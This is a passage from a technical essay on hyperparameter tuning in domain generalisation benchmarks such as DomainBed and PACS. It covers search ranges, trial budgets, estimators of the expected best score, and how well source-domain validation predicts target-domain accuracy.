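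With the original ranges, and a selection rule that always picks a good trial when there is one, the search would have scored 0.64 × 81 + 0.36 × 78 = 79.9 on average. With the narrowed ranges it scores 81. If the same happens for the other three target domains, the PACS average rises by 1.1 points with no change to the method, the budget or the selection rule. A real selection rule sometimes picks a bad trial over a good one, which can't happen with the narrowed ranges, so the true benefit could be larger.

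Target-domain results can influence the search space without anyone intending it. A researcher who has worked with PACS for years knows roughly which learning rates work, and a grid from an earlier paper may reflect results on the same target domains. *SWAD* gives no reason for the values in its grid, so a reader cannot tell whether target scores influenced them. Ramé and colleagues remark that one could adapt the mild ranges to each dataset "for better results", which would introduce the same problem unless the adaptation used only source images.

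Narrowing a search range in hindsight distorts a comparison most when only one method benefits. If ERM and its rival share a narrowed learning-rate range, both scores may be too high while the gap between them stays about right. A narrowed penalty range helps only the rival, because ERM has no penalty. Yu and colleagues propose testing each trained model on several unseen domains, since it is harder to fit settings to all of them at once.

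The opposite policy is to keep every range very wide so that nobody can accuse the researcher of peeking. This wastes trials on hopeless settings, and every method may score below what a competent user would get from it. As the penalty example above showed, some methods lose more than others, and wide ranges tend to favour ERM.

DomainBed's search range probably hurt MMD's results. DomainBed draws the strength of MMD's penalty from between 0.1 and 10. Yu and colleagues found that the training loss would not go down with that range, so they moved it to between 0.01 and 1. MMD had finished far behind ERM on DomainNet in the DomainBed study, but in the rerun both methods scored 39.3 with a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels. The pretraining, the number of steps and the number of target domains also changed, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new range. But a penalty so strong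 that the network cannot learn its training images would explain the original result well.

Yu and colleagues also made this correction without using the target domain, because the training loss comes from source images alone. I think researchers may narrow or move a range as often as necessary using evidence from the source domains, but should not use evidence from the target. On a benchmark where each domain takes a turn as the target, they need to take care to apply this rule separately to each search. Sketch accuracy can guide the search when photo is the target and sketch is a source, but not when sketch is the target.

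### Fixing a range in advance

The safest approach is to take the ranges from other datasets and write them down before computing any target score. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention a related proposal by Krueger and colleagues to choose the hyperparameters that do best across all the domains of an external dataset. In the preprint, they add that this is valid only as far as the datasets are related. The datasets can be less closely related if only the range is taken from elsewhere, because the best value on OfficeHome may be wrong for PACS and still lie within a factor of ten of the right one.

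*SWAD* does something similar for two of its settings, which control when weight averaging starts and stops. It tunes them on PACS and keeps them for all five datasets. The tuned values are outside evidence for VLCS or OfficeHome, but for PACS this is ordinary tuning, so the PACS result is a weaker test of whether the settings carry over.

The external dataset should also not be too similar to the target benchmark. DomainNet has a sketch domain, so a range chosen by accuracy on those sketches already reflects labelled sketches when PACS's sketches become the target. Using VLCS would avoid that, but the chosen range would suit drawings less well.

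A range taken from another dataset can still be too narrow or in the wrong place. The usual check is whether the best trials fall near its edges. For DomainBed's learning rate, the top tenth of the range on the logarithmic scale runs from about 0.00022 to 0.00032. If the learning rate made no difference, the winning trial would fall there one time in ten, so a single winner near the edge is no reason to extend the range. Four target domains with three repeats each give twelve winners, and four or more of them would fall in the top tenth by chance less than 3% of the time. Checking both ends of several ranges will occasionally turn up such a cluster by chance, but a cluster is still a good reason to extend the range and test values beyond the edge.

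The "best" trials have to be the ones that score highest on source images under the selection rule. Extending the range toward the trials with the highest sketch accuracy would bring back the hindsight that the fixed range was supposed to prevent.

Checking whether the best values lie at the edge of the search range is of little use for a small grid, because if a hyperparameter has only three values, two of them are edges. The highest learning rate in the 18-point grid is 0.00005, while more than half of the learning rates drawn in DomainBed are higher. If the best ERM runs repeatedly used 0.00005, the natural next step would be to try 0.0001.

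A search range can be extended without discarding the trials already run. DomainBed's learning rates span one and a half powers of ten, so 20 trials give about 13 per power of ten. Extending the range upward by half a power of ten at the same density takes about seven new trials, for a total of 27. Every method in the comparison, including ERM, should then get 27 trials over the same extended range.

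## Setting the number of trials

A search with more trials is more likely to find a high score, so a reported accuracy reflects the budget as well as the method. The coverage formula gives the chance that a search samples at least one good setting. To compare two methods, a researcher also needs to know how high the best score from $n$ trials tends to be and how quickly it rises with $n$.

### The expected best score

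Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a single trial scores $x$ or less. The best of $n$ trials is at most $x$ only if all $n$ of them are, and because the trials are independent, the probabilities multiply as in the coverage formula:

$$P(\text{best of } n \le x) = F(x)^n$$

The *expected best score* is the average of this distribution:

$$\theta_n = \int x \,\mathrm{d}\big(F(x)^n\big)$$

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting $\theta_n$ as a curve, for every budget up to the number of trials run, instead of only the final winner's score. They work on language processing, as do most people who have studied these curves since.

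If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score depends only on their mean and standard deviation.

| Number of trials | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.87 | 2.16 | 2.51 |

If ERM's accuracy on sketches has a standard deviation of one point across hyperparameter settings, a 20-trial search beats a 5-trial search by 0.7 points on average, even though the method is the same. Averaging over the four PACS domains doesn't shrink this advantage, because each target domain has its own search and each search gains 0.7 points.

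The curve flattens quickly, and going from 20 trials to 40 adds only 0.29 standard deviations, or 0.3 points in this example. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no significant improvement beyond 20 trials, but their standard errors on the PACS average were mostly 0.2 points or more, so they would have had trouble detecting a gain of that size.

### Estimating the curve from finished trials

Nobody knows $F$ exactly, but a finished search provides a sample from it. Sort the scores of $N$ finished trials from lowest to highest, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(N)}$. Dodge and colleagues replace $F$ with the share of finished trials at or below each score, which gives

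$$\hat V_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average whenever $n$ is more than one and the scores vary. Their unbiased version is

$$\hat U_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} x_{(i)}\,\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

Both are weighted averages of the scores. To see where the weights come from, suppose five trials scored 76, 80, 82, 83 and 84, and the aim is to estimate the best score from two trials.

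| Score | Weight in $\hat V_2$ | Weight in $\hat U_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | 1/25 | 0 |
| 80 | 3/25 | 1/10 |
| 82 | 5/25 | 2/10 |
| 83 | 7/25 | 3/10 |
| 84 | 9/25 | 4/10 |
| **Estimate** | **82.52** | **82.90** |

Five trials make ten different pairs. The higher score is 84 in four of these pairs, 83 in three, 82 in two and 80 in one, for an average of 82.9. The 2019 estimator instead averages over 25 ordered pairs, five of which pair a trial with itself. The estimate is low because a real search never counts the same trial twice.

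The difference grows as $n$ approaches $N$. For the best of five, $\hat U_5$ is the highest observed score, 84, while $\hat V_5$ is 83.57.

It would seem natural to prefer the unbiased estimator. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, argued against that because it also varies more from one search to the next. They simulated searches of 30 trials with roughly normal scores. The unbiased estimator had the highest variance, and the 2019 estimator had the smallest average squared error. A third estimator that they introduced varied least but was the most biased. (It would give 82.27 in the example above.)

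They also ran 100 real trials of each of two text classifiers, one of which was better at every budget, and drew simulated searches of 15 to 30 trials from the results. When $n$ was the full size of the search, the unbiased estimator ranked the worse classifier higher more often than the other two estimators did. At that $n$, its estimate is the highest observed score, so the experiment is also evidence against comparing only the best scores from two searches, as most papers do.

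The experiment covers only one pair of classifiers, though, and Tang and colleagues found a pair for which the 2019 estimator fails. One of their networks was harder to tune but performed better after enough trials. With 25 finished trials, the average 2019 estimate for budgets of 20 to 25 trials ranked the networks in the wrong order.

The bias depends on the spread of the scores. For normal scores and 20 finished trials, $\hat V_{20}$ averages 1.66 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.87, a shortfall of 0.21. At $n = 5$ the shortfall is only 0.07. The same shortfall in standard deviations lowers the estimate by more points for a method whose scores vary more. Someone comparing methods whose scores vary by different amounts should therefore use the unbiased estimator, or keep to budgets well below the number of finished trials.

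Neither estimator shows how uncertain its result is. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) took two samples of 25 trials for the same pair of networks. The harder-to-tune network overtook the other after 13 or 20 trials in one sample, depending on the estimator, but never did in the other sample.

The usual remedy, resampling the finished trials to get a confidence interval, works badly here because a resample can't contain a score above the highest one observed. Tang and colleagues simulated this with 50 finished trials, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at $n = 20$.

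Lourie and colleagues derived bands that do hold at the stated confidence, for the median best score instead of the mean. The median is also easier to interpret, since half of all searches do better and half do worse. They found that bounding the first $k$ trials of the curve at 80% confidence takes about $6.25k$ finished trials. A single DomainBed search of 20 trials therefore bounds only the first three. Pooling the three repeats gives 60 trials per target domain, enough to bound the first nine or ten. Bounding all 20 would take about 125.

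### Why real accuracies are not normal

A normal distribution has no upper limit, but accuracy does, and in practice the limit for a given method is well below 100%. Suppose a method's accuracies are spread evenly between 80 and 86. The best of $n$ trials then averages $86 - 6/(n+1)$. The table compares this with the average for a normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation (83 and 1.73).

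| Trials | Even spread from 80 to 86 | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| 20 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| 100 | 85.9 | 87.3 |

The two estimates agree at three trials, but at 100 trials the estimate that assumes a normal distribution is more than a point above the highest score the method can reach. Extrapolating to a large budget from a mean and a standard deviation will usually overestimate the best score.

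Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, explain the shape of the top of the distribution. Near the best settings, the average score falls roughly with the square of the distance from the optimum. The chance that a random trial lands within $\delta$ of the best possible average score is then proportional to $\delta^{\gamma/2}$, where $\gamma$ is the effective number of hyperparameters, those that still affect the score near the optimum. The typical gap between the best of $n$ trials and the best possible average score therefore shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/\gamma}$. Doubling the number of trials halves the gap with two effective hyperparameters, as in the even spread above, but reduces it by only 29% with four.

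They tested this with 1,024 random trials in each of three experiments. In one, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with eight hyperparameters, the pattern fitted the best 34% of the scores. They retrained some of the hyperparameter configurations 128 times each. For the better configurations, the error rate varied between seeds by only about 0.12 points, so a lucky seed could do little to push a trial above the ceiling. With noisier scores, it could push the best trial above it. However, their validation images came from the same source as the training images, and target-domain accuracy may not behave as simply.

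The other departure from a normal distribution is at the low end, because some settings, such as a very high learning rate, make training fail altogether. Suppose a fifth of a method's trials fail and score about 20%, while the rest are normally distributed with mean 84% and standard deviation 1 point. The overall mean is 71.2% and the standard deviation is 25.6 points, so the normal table would put the best of 20 trials at 119%. But only about 16 trials succeed, and the best of them averages 85.8%. Failed runs widen the distribution without raising the best score, and mainly use up part of the budget.

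Both estimators avoid these problems because they use the scores themselves and assume no particular shape for their distribution. The individual scores from a search are therefore more useful than their mean and standard deviation.

### What one more trial is worth

If scores never tie, each of 21 trials is equally likely to be the best, so the 21st has exactly a 1 in 21 chance of beating all of the previous 20, whatever the distribution of scores. By the same argument, doubling a budget has an even chance of producing a new best trial.

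The size of the gain takes a little more work. The unbiased estimator gives a simple rule for the expected contribution of the last trial:

$$\hat U_N - \hat U_{N-1} = \frac{x_{(N)} - x_{(N-1)}}{N}$$

Dividing the gap between the two highest scores by the number of trials gives an estimate of how much the last trial raised the best score on average. If the best two of 20 trials scored 85.6 and 85.0, the estimate is 0.03 points, and the next trial should add slightly less on average. The estimate is noisy because it relies on a single gap, but it gives the order of magnitude.

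Navon and Bronstein (2022), in *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning*, estimate the gain from the next trial as

$$\int_0^1 \hat F_k(x)^k\,\big(1-\hat F_k(x)\big)\,\mathrm{d}x$$

where $\hat F_k(x)$ is the share of the first $k$ trials that scored at most $x$, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. For the five scores in the earlier example, this predicts that a sixth trial would add 0.11 points. The formula leaves out any score above the current best, so it has the same downward bias as the 2019 estimator.

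They also prove that the error is at most $6\sqrt{\log k / k}$ with high probability. With $k = 20$ trials that bound is 2.3, although no gain can exceed 1, and with 10,000 trials it is still 0.18, or 18 points. The bound is of theoretical interest but too loose to use as the basis for a stopping rule.

### How equal budgets can reverse a ranking

Two hypothetical methods have normally distributed scores. Method A has a mean of 84 and a standard deviation of 1. Method B has a mean of 82 and a standard deviation of 3, perhaps because its penalty weight helps at some values and hurts at others.

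| Trials per method | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0 | 82.0 | A by 2.0 |
| 3 | 84.8 | 84.5 | A by 0.3 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 85.5 | B by 0.3 |
| 20 | 85.9 | 87.6 | B by 1.7 |
| 100 | 86.5 | 89.5 | B by 3.0 |

The curves cross between three and four trials, where the expected best is one standard deviation above the mean, because $84 + 1 = 82 + 3$. Both methods have the same budget in every row of the table, but the winner depends on which row a researcher chooses.

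These are averages over many searches, and a single comparison can easily give the opposite result. B still wins about 44% of the time with three trials each, and about 86% of the time with 20 trials each, so roughly one comparison in seven would still favour A at the larger budget.

The figures also assume that the researcher picks the winning trial by the score reported in the results table. Selecting on held-back source images captures only part of the gain from tuning, and the share it captures can differ between A and B.

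The last row is the least realistic, because both methods' scores would eventually approach a ceiling. At very large budgets, the ranking depends on those ceilings and hardly at all on the spread of the scores. If B's ceiling were 85.5, B would lose to A at 20 trials despite its larger standard deviation.

Similar reversals have occurred in real experiments. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a small neural network on a sentiment task. The expected best score was higher for logistic regression with budgets of up to about ten trials, and higher for the network with larger budgets.

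They also compared three ways of giving a network information about word meanings. The simplest was best for searches under two hours. A large pretrained component with frozen weights was best between about six hours and a day, and continuing to train that component was best with a budget of ten days. An earlier paper had recommended freezing the component, but the new results supported that only for the middle range of budgets.

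A more recent comparison shows how quickly the handicap can shrink. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 settings for each of two optimisers (the rules that update a network's weights during training). They then calculated how far the best of a few randomly chosen settings would fall short of the best of all 23.

| Settings tried | AdamW shortfall | Muon shortfall |
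|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

After tuning, Muon was better than AdamW on all four tasks when both processed the same amount of data, but by only 3% to 4% on the two language tasks. With one setting each, Muon's shortfall is about six percentage points larger than AdamW's, which could easily reverse that lead. With five settings each, the difference falls to about 1.3 points, which is too small to reverse it. However, the shortfalls are relative to a pool of 23 settings, and a wider search might find better ones for either optimiser.

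### Is the same small budget for everyone fair?

Many researchers treat an equal budget as the definition of a fair comparison. *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark suite for optimisers, says all methods must get the same computational budget, particularly when they have different numbers of hyperparameters. In domain generalisation, *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) says DomainBed's common random search promotes fair comparison. *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (2023) describes DomainBed, with its 20 choices of hyperparameters, as a fair and standard way to evaluate methods.

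Some rule about budgets is clearly better than none. An equal budget, for example, stops the inventor of a method from exaggerating its lead by giving it more trials than its rival. If the inventor of method B gave it 20 trials and gave A only three, B's lead would be 2.8 points instead of 1.7.

The table shows that giving both methods the same number of trials doesn't settle which is better. Three trials each is a fair test for someone who will run only three trials, and that person should use A. But it doesn't reliably show which method works better when properly tuned, and a researcher who concluded from it that B's idea doesn't help would be wrong.

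Small budgets, like wide ranges, tend to favour ERM. The finding that no rival beat ERM by more than a point therefore applies to tuning with about 20 trials over DomainBed's ranges, and is weaker evidence about what the rivals could do with 200 trials. Using more than 20 trials reportedly didn't help significantly, which makes a large reversal less likely. It doesn't rule out reversals of a few tenths of a point, which is about the size of many published gains.

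The result also depends on what counts as a method, and Lourie and colleagues write that "fair comparisons need fair search spaces." *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) gives the example of the optimiser Adam, which is easy to tune but potentially limited when only its learning rate is tuned, and harder to tune but much more flexible when all four of its hyperparameters are. Similarly, IRM resembles method A if its penalty weight is fixed at a sensible value, and method B if the weight is searched over six powers of ten.

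Two methods given the same number of trials can also use very different amounts of computing. In the experiments by Akhtar and colleagues, Muon processed data at 34% to 47% of AdamW's speed, so one trial of Muon took two to three times as long. If B's trials took five times as long as A's, the time for 20 trials of A would allow only four of B, and A would win by 85.9 to 85.1. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical tables, points out that fixing the time instead doesn't produce equally exhaustive searches, because models differ in how much computing they need for training and in how many attempts fail.

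*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) treats ease of tuning as part of what a comparison measures, which seems the most defensible position. It found that the optimiser most likely to perform best changes with the search budget. It therefore makes sense to compare whole curves of performance against budget, which takes no extra training once the trials are finished. If one method leads at every budget from one to 20 trials, it hardly matters which of those budgets a researcher picked. If the curves cross, researchers should report which method is better on each side of the crossing.

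### Evidence from 160,000 training runs

The largest study of how rankings change with the budget is from another field, offline policy learning, which trains a program to control a robot or play a game using only recorded behaviour. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, running up to 200 trials for each pair of algorithm and dataset. The best tenth of the trials were hardly more likely than the rest to lie near the edge of a search range, so the ranges probably weren't limiting the scores.

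They treated the full search as the reference and asked how many trials a smaller search would need to match it. On the continuous-control datasets, which mostly involve controlling simulated robots, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials. The ranking of the algorithms approached the full-budget ranking more slowly. A researcher who stopped when the scores levelled off would have had good policies but might still have ranked the algorithms incorrectly.

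This makes sense when the leading algorithms have similar scores, as they often did in this study. A gain late in the search can be small compared with the total improvement from tuning but still exceed the gap between first and second place. The gaps on PACS and OfficeHome are also small, so a flat curve there would not guarantee a stable ranking either.

On Atari games, by contrast, agreement with the final ranking rose sharply in the first 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept improving throughout the search. Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, but their two groups of datasets needed that budget for different reasons. They also acknowledge that the continuous-control rankings were still sensitive to further tuning.

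They also found that scores varied more across hyperparameter settings than across seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% after they removed outlying settings. They concluded that extra seeds can't make up for a poor search. That seems right, but the 92% figure reflects many bad settings that no search would select. Among the best quarter of settings, scores varied about as much across seeds as across hyperparameters. So when two well-tuned methods are half a point apart, seeds may matter as much as the remaining differences in tuning.

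Good starting values reduced the need for trials. For each hyperparameter, Omi and colleagues took the median value among the best tenth of trials on other datasets. On 25 unseen environments, these values raised the average of the middle half of the scores from 0.47 with the software's defaults to 0.70. Full tuning reached 0.93, so the starting values gave half the benefit of tuning without any trials on the new dataset. The same method could supply starting values for PACS, under the same restriction on target data that applies to a search range.

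These findings may not carry over to image benchmarks. The search was only partly random and also steered later trials towards settings that had already done well, so the trials weren't independent and $F(x)^n$ doesn't describe them. A purely random search might need more than 25 to 50 trials to do as well.

The scores also came from running each policy in its intended environment, which is closer to oracle selection than to training-domain validation. On PACS, a curve of accuracy on held-out source images would show when that accuracy levels off, but might reveal little about accuracy on the target domain.

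The spread of scores probably differs too. Some policies in the study scored close to zero, while others did better than the behaviour they learned from. Scores usually vary much less when fine-tuning a pretrained image network. ERM also has only four hyperparameters, fewer than any of the ten algorithms in the study. Both differences suggest that ERM would level off after fewer trials, but a rival method whose scores are sensitive to its penalty might not.

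The number of trials needed could also depend on the size of the network. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that larger language models are easier to tune. The share of random settings that came within a fixed distance of the best loss rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for models with 134 million. By the coverage formula, a 95% chance of finding at least one such setting takes 37 trials for the smaller model and ten for the larger. Those models were trained from scratch on text, and nobody has shown that a pretrained ResNet-50 is likewise easier to tune than a pretrained ResNet-18. If it is, a budget that suits one network could be several times too large or too small for the other.

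## Selecting a model from the trials

Under every rule except the oracle, a researcher picks a trial by its accuracy on source images but reports its accuracy on target images. Extra trials therefore raise the reported accuracy only to the extent that source accuracy predicts target accuracy.

### A model with two scores per trial

Each trial has a selection score, such as accuracy on held-back source images, and a target accuracy. Suppose that the two are jointly normal across trials with correlation $r$, and that target accuracy has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. A trial whose selection score is $z$ standard deviations above average then has a target accuracy of

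$$\mu + s\left(r z + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal variable, independent of $z$. It covers everything that affects target accuracy without affecting the selection score.

The researcher picks the trial with the highest $z$. This is the best of $n$ standard normals, with mean $m(n)$ and variance $v(n)$. The choice ignores $\varepsilon$, so the winner's $\varepsilon$ is an ordinary draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The chosen model's target accuracy therefore has

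$$\text{mean} = \mu + r\,s\,m(n), \qquad \text{variance} = s^2\big(1 - r^2 + r^2\,v(n)\big)$$

The values of $m(n)$ come from the earlier table of expected best scores, such as 1.87 for 20 trials and 2.51 for 100. The variance $v(n)$ is 0.28 for 20 trials and 0.18 for 100. The next table uses $s = 2$ points.

| Correlation $r$ | Gain over an average trial, 20 trials | Same, 100 trials | Standard deviation of the result, 20 trials | Same, 100 trials |
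|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

With a correlation of 0.3, a search of 20 trials gains about as much as a search of two trials with perfect selection. Increasing the search to 100 trials adds 0.4 points. The larger search is also no steadier, because $v(n)$ is multiplied by $r^2$, which is 0.09. Even with unlimited trials, the standard deviation would stay at 1.9 points.

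### DomainBed's search with 20 and 100 trials

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran a larger search for ERM on PACS, with 100 trials per target domain instead of 20. They give a standard error for each domain in this search but not for the averages. The standard errors in the table below combine the domain errors of both searches, treating them all as independent.

| Selection rule | 20 trials | 100 trials | Change | Standard error of the change |
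|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85.5 | 85.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 83.0 | 84.4 | +1.4 | 0.9 |
| Oracle | 86.7 | 88.0 | +1.3 | 0.5 |

If the oracle selects almost perfectly, its score should rise by $s \times (2.51 - 1.87)$, or 0.64 standard deviations. A rise of 1.3 points therefore implies that $s$ is about 2 points, averaged over the four domains. One standard error either way gives a range of 1.2 to 2.8. The domains are too noisy to use individually. Art supplied more than half of the rise, improving from 86.5 to 89.3. Sketch scored 82.7 with both budgets, which would mean that tuning makes no difference there.

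With $s = 2$, the oracle scores imply that an average trial scores about 83.0. Training-domain validation beat that by 2.5 points with 20 trials and 2.2 with 100, which gives correlations of about 0.67 and 0.44. For leave-one-domain-out validation, the correlations are 0 and 0.28. Under this model, that rule did no better in the 20-trial search than picking a trial at random.

These correlations are rough, and the model treats $r$ as the same for both budgets. The drop from 0.67 to 0.44 could easily be due to chance. It could also occur because source accuracy separates good trials from bad ones better than it ranks the good ones, and a larger search contains more good trials.

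The variance formula also fits reasonably well. With $r = 0$ and three repeats, the standard error for a domain should be $2/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.2 points, whatever the budget. The typical error under leave-one-domain-out validation was 1.3 points in both searches. For a perfect oracle, the formula gives 0.6 points with 20 trials and 0.5 with 100, and the observed values were 0.8 and 0.6. Results under training-domain validation varied less than the formula predicts, with typical errors of 0.6 and 0.7 points instead of about 1.0.

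Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite the larger search when they say that running more than 20 trials did not significantly improve their results. This is clearly right for training-domain validation. For anyone tuning ERM on PACS with source images alone, the larger search would have taken 1,200 runs instead of 240 and brought no improvement.

But the score under oracle selection rose by about two and a half standard errors, so the larger search did contain better networks. The remark is therefore evidence about the selection rules more than about the search, and a better rule might make the extra trials worthwhile.

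The error bars are also consistent with a modest gain. If the true correlation were 0.5, going from 20 to 100 trials would add about 0.6 points under training-domain validation, and a comparison with a standard error of 0.5 would often miss that. The experiment covers only ERM on one dataset. A competing method with a sensitive penalty weight could have a larger $s$, so extra trials would yield a larger gain at the same correlation.

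### How well source accuracy predicts target accuracy

Outside domain generalisation, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data is often very high. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the two for many image classifiers, including on satellite and wildlife pictures. It found strong correlations across network designs, hyperparameters, amounts of training data and training times. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for a dataset of tissue slides.

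The correlation between source and target accuracy can be high across very different models but much lower within a single hyperparameter search, where the trials are more alike. Suppose target accuracy follows source accuracy, with unexplained variation that has a standard deviation of 1 point. If differences in source accuracy account for a standard deviation of 10 points in target accuracy across a collection of very different models, the correlation is 0.995. If they account for only half a point across 20 runs of the same pretrained network, the correlation is 0.45, even though the relationship between the two accuracies is the same.

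Measurement error reduces it further. With sketch as the target, PACS has 1,212 held-back source images, so an accuracy of 96% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. That is as large as the differences between many good trials. (The effect on the ranking is smaller than this suggests, because similar networks tend to fail on the same images.)

*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* measured the relationship directly, using its fixed pool of 64 configurations for each target domain. The table gives two averages over the eight target domains of VLCS and OfficeHome: the rank correlation with target accuracy, and the gap in points between the chosen configuration and the best in the pool.

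| Selection score | Rank correlation, VLCS | Rank correlation, OfficeHome | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-back images from all sources | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.9 |
| Mean accuracy on left-out source domains | 0.67 | 0.98 | 2.1 |
| The same mean, minus its standard deviation across domains | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.2 |

These correlations are higher than the DomainBed results suggest for PACS. The best configurations beat the median by 2.8 to 9.5 points, so the pools contained weak configurations, which are easy to rank. Source accuracy was less useful for choosing among the top configurations. A gap of 0.9 points is as large as many published gains, but some of it is luck, because the highest of 64 noisy measurements tends to be too high.

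A high correlation over the whole pool doesn't ensure a good choice either. The plain mean over left-out domains had a higher average correlation than the mean minus the standard deviation, yet the configurations chosen with it fell almost a point further short of the best. The joint normal model can't produce this pattern, because in that model the relationship is equally strong at every level.

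Failed runs can inflate $r$, the correlation between source and target accuracy. If four of 20 trials collapse on both the source and the target images, $r$ will be close to 1 even if the two accuracies are unrelated across the other 16. A researcher who wants to know $r$ for a finished search should therefore exclude the failed runs. This requires no further evaluation if the software has already recorded target accuracies, and it doesn't leak target information into the selection if the model has already been chosen. But 20 trials give only a rough estimate. An observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.8.

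### Does leaving out a source domain help?

Although leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than training-domain validation in DomainBed, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue that it is the better rule. They treat the domains as random draws from a larger population of domains and prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the expected error on a new domain is at most

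$$\hat L + 2\mathcal R_{mn} + 2\mathcal R_n + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat L$ is the error on the training images, $n$ is the number of source domains, and $m$ is the number of images in each. The terms $\mathcal R_{mn}$ and $\mathcal R_n$ measure the complexity of the model class, meaning how easily it could fit random noise. The second complexity term appears because the model has to generalise to new domains as well as new images, so a simpler, more strongly regularised model should be best. Selecting by accuracy on the source domains would favour a model that is too complex.

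The bound is of little use for PACS. With three source domains and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term alone is 2.35, although the error can't exceed 1. That term falls below 1 only with at least 17 source domains. The bound supports the general idea that regularisation should be stronger, but it can't show which of two rules works better with three source domains.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales also point out that leaving out domains gives an unbiased estimate of error on a new domain, while held-back images from known domains give an overly optimistic one. But selection depends on how the trials rank, and adding ten points to every trial's score would not change the ranking. A noisy unbiased score can be worse for selection than a steady biased one, and an average over three left-out domains is noisy.

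Retraining also weakens leave-one-domain-out validation, because the final network is a new one, trained on all three sources after the choice is made. The selection score therefore can't reflect whether that network's initial weights were lucky. It can under training-domain validation, where DomainBed scores the same network that it later tests. If random variation from retraining has a standard deviation of 1.5 points out of a total $s$ of 2, then $r$ can't exceed $\sqrt{1 - 1.5^2/2^2}$, or 0.66, however good the selection rule is.

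Variation of that size is realistic. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* reports that when one configuration was retrained with new seeds, its target accuracy had a median standard deviation of 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 points on SVIRO, a dataset of car interiors with ten domains.

The same study tested whether left-out source domains could at least improve on training-domain validation. Its selection rule kept the 16 configurations with the best accuracy on held-back source images, then chose the one with the highest mean minus standard deviation over the left-out domains. The study fixed this rule using VLCS and OfficeHome before testing it on TerraIncognita and SVIRO. The average gain over training-domain validation was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.0. All 14 choices scored better on the left-out domains, but only five did better on the target.

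Li, Gouk and Hospedales object that the DomainBed search was too sparse to control complexity accurately. Using linear models on fixed features, where regularisation is easy to tune precisely, they found that validating on left-out domains worked better than validating on the training domains. The larger PACS search gives weak support to their objection. Its 100 trials cut the deficit of left-out-domain validation from 2.5 points to 0.8, but the standard error on that improvement is 0.9. For fine-tuned networks and a budget of about 20 trials, training-domain validation looks like the better choice, and it needs far fewer runs.

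### When the correlation is negative

In the formula for the mean, a negative $r$ means that extra trials make the result worse. With $r = -0.5$ and $s = 2$, the model selected from 20 trials scores, on average, 1.9 points below the mean of all trials, and the model selected from 100 scores 2.5 points below it.

Colored MNIST seems to work this way when the target is the domain where the correlation between colour and label is reversed, so that relying on colour leads to wrong predictions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that ERM's accuracy in that domain is 10.0% with training-domain validation and 28.7% with oracle selection.

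Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, attribute much of the poor performance of existing methods on such data to misleading cues in the validation images. To balance those images, they train a network to guess the source domain from an image and its label, which makes it learn features that vary between domains, such as colour. For each validation image, they add another with similar features but a different label. Colour no longer predicts the label in the balanced set, so relying on it no longer gives a network an advantage.

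When they also balanced the training batches, they reached 69.7% in the reversed domain, where the best possible score is 75%. That result doesn't show how much the balanced validation set contributed by itself. The method also needs source domains that differ in the misleading feature, and on PACS it isn't obvious in advance which feature that would be.

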